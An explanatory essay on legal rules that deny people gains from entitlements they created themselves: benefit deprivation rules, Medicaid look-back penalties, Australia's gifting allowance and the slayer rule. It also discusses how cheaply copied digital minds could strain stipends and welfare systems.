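# Legal doctrines that deny advantage from self-created entitlements

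## How someone can gain by creating a claim

Courts and legislatures in many countries limit what people can gain from circumstances they brought about themselves. If a person gives away their savings and then applies for a benefit meant for the poor, officials may count the money as if the person still had it. A killer generally does not inherit from the victim. A company that arranges a transaction only to qualify for a tax relief may lose the relief, and a landowner who carves an awkward plot out of a larger one may struggle to use the awkwardness as a reason for relaxing the planning rules. These rules belong to separate areas of law (social security, succession, tax and land use) and largely developed independently, but they all deal with self-created entitlements. A self-created entitlement is a claim to money, protection, votes or relief whose conditions were brought about by the person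 who gains from it.

Taken literally, that definition covers many claims that nobody objects to. People qualify for a pension by working and for child benefit by having children, as legislators intended. Causing the qualifying condition therefore cannot be enough to defeat a claim, and the doctrines differ over what else must be present. Some require a wrong, such as a killing. Others apply to lawful conduct, such as a gift to one's children, because of the reason for it or simply because of its date.

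### Creator, claimant and payer

In the simpler kind of case, people change their own circumstances in order to claim. They give away savings, leave a job or divide their land, then claim what their new circumstances entitle them to. Because the claimant arranged those circumstances, refusing the claim denies the benefit to the person responsible for them.

In the other kind of case, someone brings another being or legal person into existence, and the newcomer holds the claim but its creator benefits. For example, a business owner might set up ten companies so that each can claim a relief meant for small firms. A claimant is "manufactured" here if someone brought it into existence wholly or partly so that its claims would benefit someone other than the claimant. The creator is whoever causes the claimant to exist, such as a parent, an incorporator or a software developer. The payer is whoever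 bears the burden of the claim, usually taxpayers but sometimes an insurer or a creditor. If the claim is to a vote, the payers are the other voters, whose votes now count for less.

Someone who creates a claimant gains only if the claimant passes some of the benefit back to them. The claimant may pay its creator rent or fees, or it may be a company that distributes its profits to the creator as its owner. A person or entity that passes on a benefit to someone who could not have claimed it directly is called a conduit.

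When the creator and the claimant are different persons, the claimant may be in need without being at fault. People who gave away their savings and now cannot pay for food are at least partly responsible for their situation. A claimant created by somebody else may need the money just as badly, but did not exist when the creator made the plan. Refusing the claim would still defeat the plan, but it would harm an innocent party. This problem is mild with companies, because a company does not suffer when an official refuses its claim, although its employees and creditors may. It is serious with children, but parents usually cannot profit this way, because a child normally costs them far more than any allowance brings in. If a claimant could suffer and was also cheap to create and keep, refusing the claim could harm an innocent party, while granting it could reward the creator.

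### Why the question arises for digital minds

Digital minds, meaning minds that run on computer hardware, might be claimants of that sort. They would have claims of their own only if they had moral status. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, use the standard definition, under which an entity has moral status if and only if it or its interests matter morally, to some degree, for the entity's own sake. A hammer has none, since people look after hammers for the sake of whoever uses them. Philosophers dispute whether a computer could have moral status. Many tie it to consciousness, and some hold that consciousness requires a biological brain.

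In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, a study for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Shiller (2026) judges that digital minds remain largely hypothetical but thinks there could be hundreds of millions of them by the early 2030s. He counts systems by observable traits, such as stable goals, a coherent personality and the ability to learn, and leaves open whether they experience anything. His figure is therefore best read as a guess at how many systems people might be tempted to treat as claimants, not how many would have a valid claim. He also warns that individuals are hard to count when one model on one cluster of chips can hold conversations as a hundred different virtual friends. A law that paid per mind would first have to define what counts as one mind.

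A claim could also be stronger than any human claim that courts have dealt with. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) introduced the term super-beneficiary for a being "superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources". The idea descends from Robert Nozick's 1974 "utility monster", a creature that gains so much more from others' sacrifices than they lose that a strict utilitarian, who cares only about total well-being, would have to give it everything. The paper distinguishes super-beneficiaries from super-patients, whose interests count for more because their moral status is higher than a human's. Super-patients are the more controversial idea, since many philosophers think that no moral status can be higher than full human status.

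Shulman and Bostrom list nine routes to superhuman welfare. A mind on fast hardware might live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. Designers could leave out the boredom and tolerance that dull human pleasures. On theories that equate well-being with getting what one wants, they could install wants that are easy to satisfy, such as a wish for there to be at least fourteen stars. Not every route works on every theory of well-being, and strength of preference is especially hard to compare between minds. But most of the routes are design decisions, so a manufacturer could partly control how strong a claim the minds it creates would have.

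Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 researchers, forecasters and other participants in February and March 2025. The sample probably over-represents people who think digital minds are important. The median estimate of the chance that someone will have created a computer system with subjective experience was 20% by 2030 and 50% by 2050. Participants were then told to assume that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system created by 2040. Their median estimate was that digital minds would take five years to match the combined welfare capacity of a billion humans. For ten years after the first digital mind, the median estimates were that companies would produce 65% of digital minds, that humans would create 37% intentionally, and that minds with over 1,000 times a human's welfare capacity would account for 7.5% of digital welfare. The 37% includes digital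 minds created intentionally for any reason, so it doesn't measure how many would be created for the sake of their claims.

If those participants are roughly right, numbers would matter sooner than extraordinary individuals. Anyone with spare hardware can copy software exactly and quickly, so Shulman and Bostrom infer that a small population of digital minds could grow exponentially until something else, such as energy or chips, ran short. This would affect a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone that governments might fund from taxes if advanced AI put many people out of work. If digital minds have at least as strong a claim to the payment as humans do, every copy is a new recipient. Competition among copies may also push their wages down towards the cost of running them, leaving little wage income to tax. A government that insists on equal payments must then let them fall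 below what a human can live on. If it instead distributes the money according to how much good it does, the money will go to the digital minds, because a sum that keeps a human alive for a day might keep a digital mind running for a year.

Suppose a hypothetical fund pays out 1 billion a month, split equally among a million humans, so that each gets 1,000. If nine million digital minds gained equal rights to the fund, everyone's share would drop to 100. A population of 1,000 such minds that doubled every month would pass nine million within fourteen months. Shulman and Bostrom see the same problem in elections, where digital minds that reproduce quickly could become an enormous majority of the voters.

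The argument does not depend on the minds being digital. Shulman and Bostrom ask the reader to imagine that people could pour garden debris into a reactor and get a baby every few minutes. They expect that societies would soon restrict reproduction, for example with bonds or quotas, because otherwise a few irresponsible parents could bankrupt any welfare system. Humans reproduce slowly, which has kept that problem remote. In their later paper, they say that with digital minds, a universal safety net would need rules on reproduction in the short run.

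*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* confuses the total well-being of digital minds with how efficiently each one turns resources into well-being. A large population of digital minds may hold most of the world's well-being even if none of them is more efficient than a human. The criticism is correct, and it matters for the law as well, because a creator can enlarge a claim either by adding claimants or by building one with greater needs, and a rule against one method may not cover the other. The commentary also finds little evidence for the assumption that digital minds will be cheap to support. If they are expensive, much of the worry goes away.

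Its other relevant objection is that fairness does not require equal payments. Many states give disabled people benefits that others do not get, and few people call this unfair discrimination. A state could likewise pay humans more than digital minds if humans need more to live on. This answers the point about the size of each payment but does less to address the number of payments. If humans kept their 1,000 and each of the nine million minds received only 20, the minds would add 180 million a month to the bill, and that amount would double each time their population doubled.

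### An invented example: the firm with a thousand minds

Shulman and Bostrom's argument does not depend on anyone scheming, because minds that copy themselves for their own reasons would also drain the fund. But someone else may be making the copies, possibly for money. In their later paper, they count both the original developer and whoever causes a particular instance to exist as an AI's creators, and they note that profit-seeking firms may lack the instincts and sympathies of parents.

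Consider, then, an invented firm that makes 1,000 digital minds. A statute entitles each of them to a public stipend of 100 a month. The minds need computing power to go on existing, and the firm is the only host that can supply it. It charges each mind 100 a month for computing that costs it 20. The treasury therefore pays out 100,000 a month, the firm spends 20,000, and it keeps 80,000. Each mind stays in existence and ends the month with nothing. In general the firm's monthly gain is

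G = N × (p − c),

where N is the number of minds, p the price of hosting and c its cost per mind. If the minds have no other income, p cannot rise above the stipend.

Because copying is cheap, the firm can raise N almost at will until its hardware runs out. The price it can charge, however, depends on the minds being captive. If a rival offered hosting at 30 and the minds were free to move, the firm would have to lower its price to about 30. Its gain would shrink to 10,000 a month, and each mind would have 70 left to spend. Still, the assumption of a single host is plausible. Bostrom and Shulman warn that someone could create, imprison and mistreat digital minds invisibly within one privately owned computer.

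The stipend is the more doubtful assumption. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) states that digital people will have no legally protected rights by default, and makes a case for granting them rights to hold property, make contracts, and perhaps bring tort claims (civil claims for harm) against humans. A mind would need the first two rights to receive a stipend and pay it to a host. Rights meant to protect digital minds would thus also let the firm profit, although the right to sue might give a mind some recourse against the firm.

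The complaint against the firm is that it created the minds' need for computing and then sold the computing at five times its cost. Nobody in the example has lied. The minds exist, need the computing, and meet the statute's conditions.

### Sources of law and the four usual responses

Whether anyone could act on that complaint depends partly on where the relevant law comes from. English law, on which the United States and many other countries built their own, has three main sources: common law, equity and statute. *TSEM6003*, a page of UK government guidance on trusts and estates, explains that common law evolved over the years, while equity began as a body of rules and principles that the Lord Chancellor applied in his own courts to soften the common law where it caused injustice. Legislatures enact statutes, which can alter both common law and equity. The same courts now administer all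 three.

The old division between common law and equity still affects what a judge can do. Caroline Derry, in an Open University discussion, explains that a court must award damages to a claimant who wins at common law, but that equitable remedies, including damages, are discretionary. A judge with discretion can consider how the claimant behaved. An official who administers a statutory benefit usually has less discretion, and must pay those who meet the conditions unless the statute, or a principle for interpreting it, gives a reason to refuse. In the example, distaste for the firm's business would not be such a reason.

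Where the law does respond, it usually does so in one of four ways. One is disallowance, which means refusing the advantage without adding a further penalty. The stipends stop and the firm loses its 80,000, but the money that kept the minds running is also gone. The minds stop too unless the firm chooses to spend 20,000 a month on them.

Attribution means treating one person's assets, acts or claims as another's. If the stipend were only for the poor, an official could count the firm's wealth as belonging to each mind, and none would qualify. Or the official could treat all 1,000 minds as one claimant and pay 100 in total. A firm that kept every mind running would then lose 19,900 a month.

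Disgorgement is an order to hand over the profit from a wrong, whatever loss the victim suffered. It leaves the claim itself intact. Two US Supreme Court decisions address its use by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the country's financial markets regulator. According to a Mondaq commentary, *Liu v. SEC* (2020) limited disgorgement to net profits, which in the example would be 80,000 a month rather than the 100,000 the firm takes in. In *Sripetch v. SEC*, on 4 June 2026, the justices held unanimously that the SEC need not prove that investors lost money. *Supreme Court Rejects Investor Loss Requirement for SEC Disgorgement* (Cadigan, Shah and Skey, 2026) traces this holding to traditional principles of equity. The ruling would help a treasury that could hardly show a loss because it had paid exactly what its own statute required. However, both cases concern securities law, and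 disgorgement requires a wrong. Charging a captive customer a high price may not be a wrong until a legislature makes it one.

A penalty takes more than the gain. If a court ordered the firm to hand over a month's profit and fined it a further 50,000, the firm would end that month 50,000 worse off than if it had never begun the scheme. The argument for a penalty is that some schemes go undetected. If the authorities catch only one in two, disgorgement alone still leaves schemers 40,000 a month ahead on average.

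## Giving money away to qualify for benefits

Means-tested benefits go to people with little income and few savings, so one way to qualify is to give savings away. Universal credit, the main means-tested benefit for working-age people in Britain, is not available to anyone with more than £16,000 in savings and other capital, and capital above £6,000 reduces the payment. A man with £20,000 could transfer it to his daughter, claim the benefit, and hope that she will help him later.

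Regulation 50 of *The Universal Credit Regulations 2013* (2013) removes most of the advantage of giving money away to qualify for universal credit. If people deprive themselves of capital to get the benefit, or to get more of it, officials must treat them as still having that capital, which is then called notional capital. A ministerial answer in Hansard (1981) describes a similar rule for supplementary benefit, an earlier means-tested payment, although officials could then choose whether to count the money. HMRC, the tax authority, applied much the same test to income while it ran tax credits. Its manual page *Notional Income* gives the example of a claimant who signs an occupational pension over to someone else.

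### How officials decide

The first step is to establish whether the claimant still has the money. Once officials have shown that the claimant recently had it, the claimant must prove, on the balance of probability, that they no longer do, according to an earlier decision, R(SB) 38/85, as quoted by a welfare adviser on the rightsnet forum. If they cannot explain where the money went, a tribunal may conclude that they still have it, and the question of notional capital does not arise.

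If the money has gone, officials must decide whether the claimant "deprived" themselves of it, which can happen through a purchase as well as a gift. In *R(IS) 13/94*, a woman had put down a deposit to buy her council house. The Social Security Commissioner, who at that time heard appeals on points of law from benefit tribunals, held that she had deprived herself of capital even though she received a stake in the house in return. Most disputes are therefore about why the claimant parted with the money.

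A claimant may have several reasons for parting with money, and getting the benefit need not be the main one, as long as it was a "significant operative purpose". Commissioner J. G. Monroe, who was apparently the first to use the phrase, imagined a man with £1,000 more than the limit who spends it on wall-to-wall carpets so that he can start claiming at once. He wants the carpets, but he has also deprived himself of the £1,000 in order to claim.

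*R(SB)9/91* (1990) applied the test to a gift within a family. A woman who owned her home had a stroke and went into hospital in November 1985. In April 1986 she gave the house to her two daughters, and about three weeks later she moved into a nursing home and began receiving supplementary benefit again. The house sold in January 1987 for £26,000. Commissioner D. G. Rice accepted that her main motive was doubtless to benefit her children, but found that obtaining the benefit was also a significant purpose. He held that officials must show a positive intention to secure the benefit, not just that the gift naturally led to a claim, since any large gift by a person of modest means might do so. The woman lost, but only for the period after the sale, because officials had to ignore the value of the house until then.

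Claimants can't intend to get round a capital limit unless they know something about it. According to Garden Court Chambers' *The Deprivation of Capital Rule in Welfare Benefits* (2012), a summary of the case law, a tribunal must make a positive finding that the claimant knew a limit existed. This knowledge alone doesn't prove that the claimant planned to claim benefits. In 2011 the Upper Tribunal accepted that someone who knows about housing benefit may simply not have thought about it when they parted with the money.

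In *R(H) 1/06* (2005) a tribunal inferred too much from a claimant's knowledge of the capital limit and his careless spending. The claimant, who had schizophrenia, inherited money from his aunt in late 2001. On 2 January 2002 he telephoned the council to say that he had more than £16,000 and no longer wanted housing benefit. Four months later he claimed again, with about £14,000 left, and the council paid him £1,820.50 over the next five months. It then decided that he had deprived himself of £68,845 in order to claim, and that he must repay the benefit. The tribunal agreed because he knew the limit, had spent heavily on alcohol, holidays and things for his home, and in its view was not too ill to realise that this was imprudent.

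Commissioner P. L. Howell overturned the decision. The test is subjective. It depends on what the particular claimant intended, and a person can waste money without intending to claim a benefit. The tribunal had also relied on figures that could not be right. About £31,000 of the inheritance did not arrive until January 2003, well after the second claim. Bank statements showed that the man spent a little over £23,000 between the telephone call and that claim, and he said more than £6,700 of it went on debts that two banks had passed to collection agencies. Howell sent the case back to a new tribunal to decide the man's purpose. He acknowledged that direct evidence of purpose is rare. Tribunals usually have to infer purpose from what the claimant knew, what they did with the money and when, and how soon they claimed.

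### Debts, reasonable spending and the shrinking of notional capital

Under the two exceptions in regulation 50, claimants do not deprive themselves of capital if they use it to pay or reduce a debt they owe, or to buy goods or services when the spending is reasonable in their circumstances. The debt exception goes further than the older case law. In *R(SB) 12/91* (1991) the Commissioner reasoned that people who pay a debt that is already due have only one purpose, to meet it, but that people who pay off a mortgage early are making a choice, so a tribunal must look into their reasons. Regulation 50 does not require the debt to be due. The exception for reasonable spending might now also protect the man with the carpets, if his floors needed them.

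The equivalent regulation for pensioners' housing benefit, *Notional capital*, has the same exceptions and also covers people who hold savings through a company. If a claimant is in effect the sole owner of a company, officials attribute the company's capital to the claimant, except while the claimant is working in the business.

Notional capital falls over time, because someone who had kept the money would have had to live on it. *Deprivation of capital*, guidance for universal credit staff, sets out how to calculate the reduction. While notional capital is above £16,000, the claimant gets nothing, and officials reduce the notional capital each month by the award they would otherwise have paid. Between £6,000 and £16,000, they assume that each £250 (or part of £250) above £6,000 produces £4.35 a month. They deduct this assumed income from the award and reduce the notional capital by the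 same amount.

Suppose the man who gave his daughter £20,000 has nothing left and would otherwise receive £500 a month. His notional capital takes eight months to fall to £16,000, and in that time he loses £4,000 in benefit. In the ninth month officials assume an income of 40 × £4.35 = £174 and pay him £326. The notional capital then falls more and more slowly, because the assumed income shrinks with it, and would take more than three years to go from £16,000 to £11,000. But it falls by exactly the amount of benefit he loses, so he never loses more than he gave away. Regulation 50 is therefore a rule of disallowance, and a person who might escape notice has little to lose by trying, unless officials treat a false statement on the claim as fraud.

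### Charges for social care

English councils use a similar test when they charge for social care, including places in care homes. A person with more than £23,250 generally pays the full cost. Kent County Council's *Deprivation of assets practice guidance* quotes the national guidance, which defines deprivation as intentionally reducing one's assets in order to be charged less for care. Bath and North East Somerset Council tells residents that avoiding charges must have been the only reason or a significant one. Councils also consider whether the giver could reasonably have expected, at the time of the gift, to need care and to contribute to its cost. Age UK's *Deprivation of assets* explains that a gift might not count as deprivation if the giver was fit and healthy and could not have imagined needing care.

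A council assessing someone's care fees can take a gift into account however long ago it was made. *Deprivation of assets to avoid paying for care home fees* (2025), a guide for families, rejects the common belief that councils must ignore gifts made seven years before the giver enters a care home. That belief may come from the seven-year rule in inheritance tax. The time since the gift still matters as evidence, because a council will find it much harder to prove that someone made a gift to avoid care charges if the giver was healthy at the time and lived independently for another fifteen years.

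Cheshire West and Chester Council's *Deprivation of assets and/or income* tells residents that people they have given assets to might also become liable for the cost of their care. Under section 70 of the Care Act 2014, the recipient can owe the council the charges the giver avoided, up to the value of the benefit the recipient got from the transfer.

The two remedies used to have different time limits. An Act of 1983 let councils pursue recipients only for transfers made within roughly the six months before the giver entered care. Legal Action Group's *Yule v South Lanarkshire Council* (1998) summarises a Scottish case about a woman who had given her home to her granddaughter in February 1995 while keeping the right to live there. The court held that the six-month limit did not stop the council from counting the home as the woman's own capital. So a council could treat an older gift as the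 giver's notional capital even when it could no longer recover anything from the recipient.

### The American look-back period

In the United States, officials first look at the date of the gift. Medicaid, which the federal government and the states fund, covers health care for people with low incomes and is the largest payer for nursing homes. To qualify, a single person in most states can have no more than about $2,000 in countable assets. A home, a car and prepaid funeral arrangements usually do not count, within limits. *Medicaid Long-Term Care* (2007), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, explains what happens if an applicant has given other assets away.

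The state examines everything that the applicant, or the applicant's spouse, transferred in the 60 months before the application. This is the look-back period. If the applicant received less than fair market value for something, the state presumes that the transfer was an attempt to qualify. It then refuses to pay for long-term care for a penalty period of

penalty in months = amount given away ÷ average monthly cost of private nursing care.

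The average cost of care is for the state or, if the state chooses, the local area. If a woman gave her son $120,000 and the average is $10,000 a month, the penalty is 12 months without coverage.

The penalty's starting date matters as much as its length. Until 2006 the look-back period was generally 36 months, and the penalty started at about the date of the gift. If the woman had made her gift two years before she applied, the twelve months would have run out a year before she needed Medicaid. The Deficit Reduction Act of 2005, signed in February 2006, extended the look-back period to 60 months. The penalty now begins only when the applicant would otherwise be receiving Medicaid cover for long-term care, or at the time of the gift if that is later. The woman's twelve months therefore begin when she is in a nursing home and has spent almost everything she had left.

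Some transfers are exempt, including gifts to a spouse or a disabled child, and the gift of a home to an adult child who has lived there and cared for the applicant for a specified time. Other applicants can escape the penalty by showing that they made the transfer exclusively for purposes other than qualifying for Medicaid. This is harder than defeating a claim of deprivation in Britain, where officials must prove that gaining the benefit was a significant purpose of the transfer. An American applicant must prove that it was no part of the purpose. The trade publication McKnight's, describing a Congressional Research Service report on the 2005 Act, noted that states had generally failed to prevent penalties on elderly people who had not intended to gain Medicaid. A state must also waive the penalty if it would cause undue hardship, which means depriving the applicant of food, clothing, shelter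 or other necessities, or of medical care to the point of endangering health or life.

A fixed period also protects some people who gave money away in order to qualify. Suppose the woman gave away $900,000 and could pay for her own care until she applied. She would face 90 months without cover if she applied after 59 months, but none if she waited until the sixty-first month, even if she had written at the time that she was making the gift to get Medicaid.

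### Australia's gifting allowance

Under Australia's age pension rules, a pensioner can give away up to A$10,000 in a financial year, and up to A$30,000 over five financial years, without affecting the pension. Anything above either limit counts as the pensioner's own asset for five years from the date of the gift, and officials assume that it earns income. The rule covers wedding presents as well as deliberate planning, and it also applies to gifts made in the five years before a claim.

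A pensioner who gave a child A$50,000 in one year would have A$40,000 of it counted as an asset. If the pensioner's assets were already above the level at which the pension starts to fall, the A$40,000 would reduce the pension by A$120 a fortnight, or about A$15,600 over five years. That is much less than the gift, so the Australian rule is milder than the other two for most large gifts. It also lets families know in advance exactly how much pension a gift will cost them. However, anyone who can afford to give away the allowed amount can do so without losing any pension, whatever their motive.

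### How common these transfers are

Complaints about wealthy families who get the state to pay for nursing homes helped bring about the 2005 Act, but lawmakers had little data. When GAO (2005) contacted nine states, none tracked or analysed transfers or the penalties they imposed. For its 2007 study, GAO randomly sampled 540 Medicaid nursing home applications from nine counties in Maryland, Pennsylvania and South Carolina. Of the 465 applicants whom states eventually approved, 47 (about 10%) had transferred assets for less than their value in the previous 36 months. The median total transferred by these applicants was $15,152, and the totals ranged from $1,000 to $201,516.

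The old penalty rules had almost no effect on these people. Only two of the 47 had to wait for Medicaid, one for a month and the other for six. In 36 cases the penalty had expired before the person applied, and in the other nine the gift was worth less than a month's care, which at that time meant no penalty. GAO calculated that all 47 people would have had to wait under the new rules, with a median delay of about three months and a maximum of more than 47 months.

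A second study, GAO's *Medicaid* (2014), looked at 294 approved applications in Florida, New York and South Carolina after the change. Fifteen of the applicants (5%), 14 of them from New York, had made such transfers, and the median amount was $24,608. The two studies covered different counties and neither was nationally representative, so they don't show that the 2005 Act halved the practice.

The figures also depend on how thoroughly officials search for transfers. In the 2007 study, the share of approved applicants with transfers ranged from 4% in one Pennsylvania county to 24% in one in South Carolina. South Carolina officials searched property tax records and found about half of the state's transfers, including a house worth $84,700 that a woman had sold to her son for $5. Officials found only 9% of transfers in Maryland and 4% in Pennsylvania, and applicants reported the rest. Differences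 in detection therefore probably explain some of the gap between states, and the true rate in the less thorough counties may be higher than the recorded rate.

Survey data also suggest that these transfers are small. GAO used a national panel survey of older Americans to compare nursing home residents on Medicaid with other residents. When they entered the home, 9.2% of the Medicaid group reported having transferred cash to relatives, against 23.2% of the others. The median Medicaid resident had $48 in assets other than a home, and most never had much to give away. KFF's *Asset Transfer and Nursing Home Use*, a brief from a health policy organisation, reports that among people who qualified for Medicaid on admission, half had transferred less than $5,000 and only 13% more than $50,000.

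The Center for Long-Term Care Reform's *LTC Bullet*, a newsletter from an advocacy group that wants tighter rules, complained that GAO's 2005 report "asks the wrong questions, uses the wrong data". The complaint has some merit, because these counts omit people who gave money away six years before applying or who reduced their assets by a method that officials accept as a fair exchange. The studies are good evidence that penalised gifts are uncommon, but weaker evidence about planning in general.

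### How planners work around the rules

For the 2014 study, GAO staff posed as customers and called 17 law offices that advertised help with Medicaid. They also interviewed lawyers and officials. About a quarter of the application files contained signs that a lawyer or financial planner had helped.

The simplest method is to buy things that do not count as assets. Officials in 10 of 12 counties said applicants commonly bought prepaid funerals, and others described spending on new roofs and carpets. Commissioner Monroe would have asked why the applicant needed the carpet, but the American penalty applies only to transfers for less than fair value, so buying a carpet at a fair price does not trigger it.

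Families can also present a gift as payment for services. Of the 294 approved applicants, 16 had paid someone for personal services such as shopping and lifts to medical appointments. One had paid a son a lump sum of $134,316 for 20 hours of help a week at $35 an hour over an estimated 3.7 years. Officials accepted all 16 contracts as fair value. Some of the help was doubtless real, and a relative who gives up paid work to provide care has a good claim to payment. But an official who sees only the contract can't easily tell real care from a disguised gift.

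A cleverer method, "reverse half-a-loaf", uses the penalty formula itself. The applicant gives away part of the money and lends the rest to a relative, who repays it in instalments that cover nursing care until the penalty ends. If W is the applicant's money, C the monthly cost of care and I the applicant's other monthly income, the largest gift g that leaves enough to pay for the penalty period is

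g = W ÷ (2 − I/C).

If W is $240,000, C is $10,000 and the applicant has no other income, the applicant can give away $120,000. Loan repayments of $10,000 a month pay for care during the resulting 12-month penalty, and Medicaid pays afterwards. Without the plan, the money would have paid for 24 months of care and left nothing for the family. An income of $2,000 a month raises the gift to about $133,000, consistent with one law office's remark to GAO that people with larger incomes can give away more. GAO found five applicants who seemed to have used a version of this method. One had given his children $62,470, incurred a six-month penalty, and lent one of them $63,118, to be repaid at $10,543 a month over those six months.

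In a married couple, a healthy spouse who remains at home can also keep the couple's assets and refuse to contribute. The state must then decide whether to sue for support, and some states never do. Thirteen of the 70 married applicants in the sample relied on such a refusal. Their spouses kept a median of $291,888, not counting any home, and two kept more than $1 million. These sums are far larger than the typical penalised gift, so the 2005 Act seems to have treated a gift of a few thousand dollars to a grandchild more harshly than much larger amounts kept within a marriage.

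British advice is mostly about evidence of why a gift was made. Advisers in MoneyWeek's *What are ‘deprivation of assets’ care cost rules?* suggest that people make gifts while they are healthy and keep letters or notes recording a genuine reason unrelated to care. This can protect an honest giver from suspicion years later, but it can equally help a well-advised family create a record of the right purpose. Families without an adviser are at a disadvantage because they have only their memories to rely on.

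### Penalties on people who cannot get the money back

The main objection to the American penalty is that it starts when the giver can do least about it. The median applicant in GAO's 2014 sample was 84, and 80% were already living in a nursing home or similar facility. An applicant may have made the gift more than four years earlier, and the child who received it may have spent it. Because the penalty begins only once the applicant is otherwise eligible, it falls on people who have almost nothing left. A British benefit claimant with notional capital may be in similar trouble, but usually has to find less each month than a nursing home costs.

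The hardship waiver is supposed to deal with this, but a nursing home resident without money nearly always needs care for their health and has nowhere else to live, so most people facing a penalty would qualify if states read the waiver literally. The penalty would then deter hardly anyone, while a narrow reading would leave some frail people without care or dependent on a nursing home that goes unpaid. Congress let nursing homes protect themselves by applying for the waiver on a resident's behalf, with the resident's consent. Officials in the three states covered by the 2007 study told GAO that they had received few requests before the 2005 Act and expected more. The federal agency in charge of Medicaid commented that delays for people who had transferred assets would mean the Act was working as Congress intended.

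If the state could recover the money from the person who now has it, fewer people would face this choice. The English care rule has this advantage because it lets a council seek payment from the child who took the house, as well as count the house against the parent. A recipient who has spent the money may be unable to pay at once, but will usually be younger than the giver and better able to earn it back.

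## Killers who inherit and the rule against profiting from a wrong

People who give away savings to qualify for a benefit usually break no law, so officials who want to refuse them must rely on the purpose or date of the gift. Someone who kills a relative and then claims the inheritance has committed a serious crime, and under the modern forfeiture rule, which Americans call the slayer rule, killers lose what they would have gained from the victim's death. But for decades judges in many American states let killers inherit, because the statutes on wills and inheritance made no exception for them.

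### Riggs v. Palmer

In August 1880 Francis Palmer, an elderly New York farmer, made a will that left small legacies to his two daughters and almost everything else to his grandson Elmer, who lived with him. Palmer remarried in March 1882 and gave some sign that he meant to change the will. Elmer, who was 16 and knew what the will left him, poisoned him. Elmer was convicted of second-degree murder, and his aunts sued to stop him from taking the estate. They lost twice in the lower courts, but in 1889 New York's highest court ruled in their favour in *Riggs v. Palmer*, with two judges dissenting. Judge Robert Earl wrote the majority opinion, and Judge Gray wrote a dissent.

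Earl admitted that the statutes on wills, read literally, gave Elmer the property. But he thought judges should ask how the legislature would have answered if asked about the case. He reasoned that lawmakers wanted property to go to the people whom testators chose, and could not have meant to reward a beneficiary who murdered the testator to bring the will into effect. Earl cited a law in Bologna that severely punished anyone who drew blood in the streets. Judges there had refused to apply it to a barber who opened a customer's vein.

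Earl also argued that old maxims of the common law limit every statute and contract, including the maxim that nobody may "acquire property by his own crime". Three years earlier, the US Supreme Court had held that a man who murdered someone whose life he had insured could not collect on the policy. Earl would have applied the same reasoning to a wife who murders her husband and then claims a widow's share of his estate, because she should not be able to rely on "a widowhood which she has wickedly and intentionally created".

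Gray sympathised with the aunts but thought that the legislature had left the judges no choice. The statute listed the ways a testator could revoke or alter a will, and ruled out all others. Earlier courts had applied such lists strictly. In 1820 a Kentucky court upheld a will even though the beneficiary had snatched it away to stop the testator from destroying it. Gray thought the insurance case did not help, because a policy is a contract into which a judge can read conditions, whereas Elmer had made no agreement with his grandfather. He argued that by giving the estate to the aunts, the court was in effect writing Palmer a new will. He also thought it was adding to Elmer's punishment, which the criminal law had already fixed and judges had no power to increase.

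Earl replied that the decision took no property from Elmer and only prevented him from acquiring some by crime. The disagreement is about when the property became Elmer's. If he owned it from the moment his grandfather died, taking it away was an extra penalty. If a murder could not make him the owner, he lost nothing that was his, and the decision was a disallowance. Earl's view has the advantage of explaining why the amount Elmer lost depended on what his grandfather happened to own. That would be an odd way to measure a punishment, since a boy who poisoned a penniless grandfather would have lost nothing.

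Still, the judges may have wanted to punish Elmer. He went free after only four years, according to *Riggs v. Palmer*, a history of the case by the Historical Society of the New York Courts. William Meyer, who published a book about the case in 2024, has suggested that outrage at this lenient sentence influenced the majority, the history reports.

Most American courts at first sided with Gray. In *Self-Made Heirship Through Murder*, written in the 1920s, the St Louis lawyer William Woerner found that Missouri's highest court had followed *Riggs* in 1908, but that courts in Pennsylvania, Ohio and at least nine other states had refused to read an exception into their statutes. Nebraska's highest court first agreed with Earl but reversed itself three and a half years later.

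Legislatures eventually enacted the exception that Gray had said only they could make. Some early statutes had gaps, and courts that disliked adding to statutes did not fill them. For instance, a federal court let a woman inherit Oklahoma land from the husband she had killed, because a Kansas court had convicted her.

### Why the principle does not always win

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin used *Riggs* in the 1960s to attack the idea that law consists entirely of rules. He distinguished rules from principles, as the University of Groningen's *Dworkin on rules and principles* summarises. A rule either applies or does not, so if a will needs three witnesses, a will with two is invalid. A principle, such as the one against profiting from a wrong, has a weight that a judge must balance against other considerations. Dworkin argued that the majority in *Riggs* treated this principle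 as binding law even though no legislature had enacted it.

His main opponents were legal positivists, who hold that what counts as law depends on social facts, such as what legislatures enact and judges accept. A positivist can answer that judges had accepted the maxim for centuries, so it too became law through social practice. The decisions that Woerner collected complicate the case as an example for either side. Judges in Pennsylvania knew the same maxim and concluded that it could not override a clear statute, so it is hard to argue that existing law plainly required Earl's result.

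Dworkin acknowledges, in a passage quoted on the economics blog Uneasy Money, that the law sometimes lets people profit from their wrongs. His best-known example is adverse possession, under which people who occupy someone else's land without permission for long enough can become its owners. Similarly, an employee who breaks a contract to take a better-paid job may owe the old employer damages but usually keeps the new salary.

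These exceptions exist because other purposes matter more than denying a wrongdoer the gain. Adverse possession settles who owns land after the previous owner has neglected it for years, and a free labour market needs people to be able to change jobs. Anyone who asks a court to take a gain away must therefore consider what purpose the law serves by leaving it in place, as well as showing that someone did wrong and gained by it.

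### Which killings count

Elmer killed for the money, but most killers who lose an inheritance under these rules did not. In *Van Alstyne v. Tuffy*, a 1918 New York case about a man who had murdered his wife, the judge found no evidence that he killed her to get her land and held that the claimants did not need to prove that motive. A killer loses the inheritance because of the wrong, whatever the motive, whereas the British benefit rules depend on the claimant's purpose.

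It is difficult to decide which killings are wrong enough to bar the killer from inheriting. American statutes usually cover only intentional and criminal killings. In New York, as Farrell Fritz's *The Slayer Rule Revisited* (2012) explains, killers can still inherit if the death was an accident, if they acted in self-defence, or if they lacked a guilty state of mind because of a disability.

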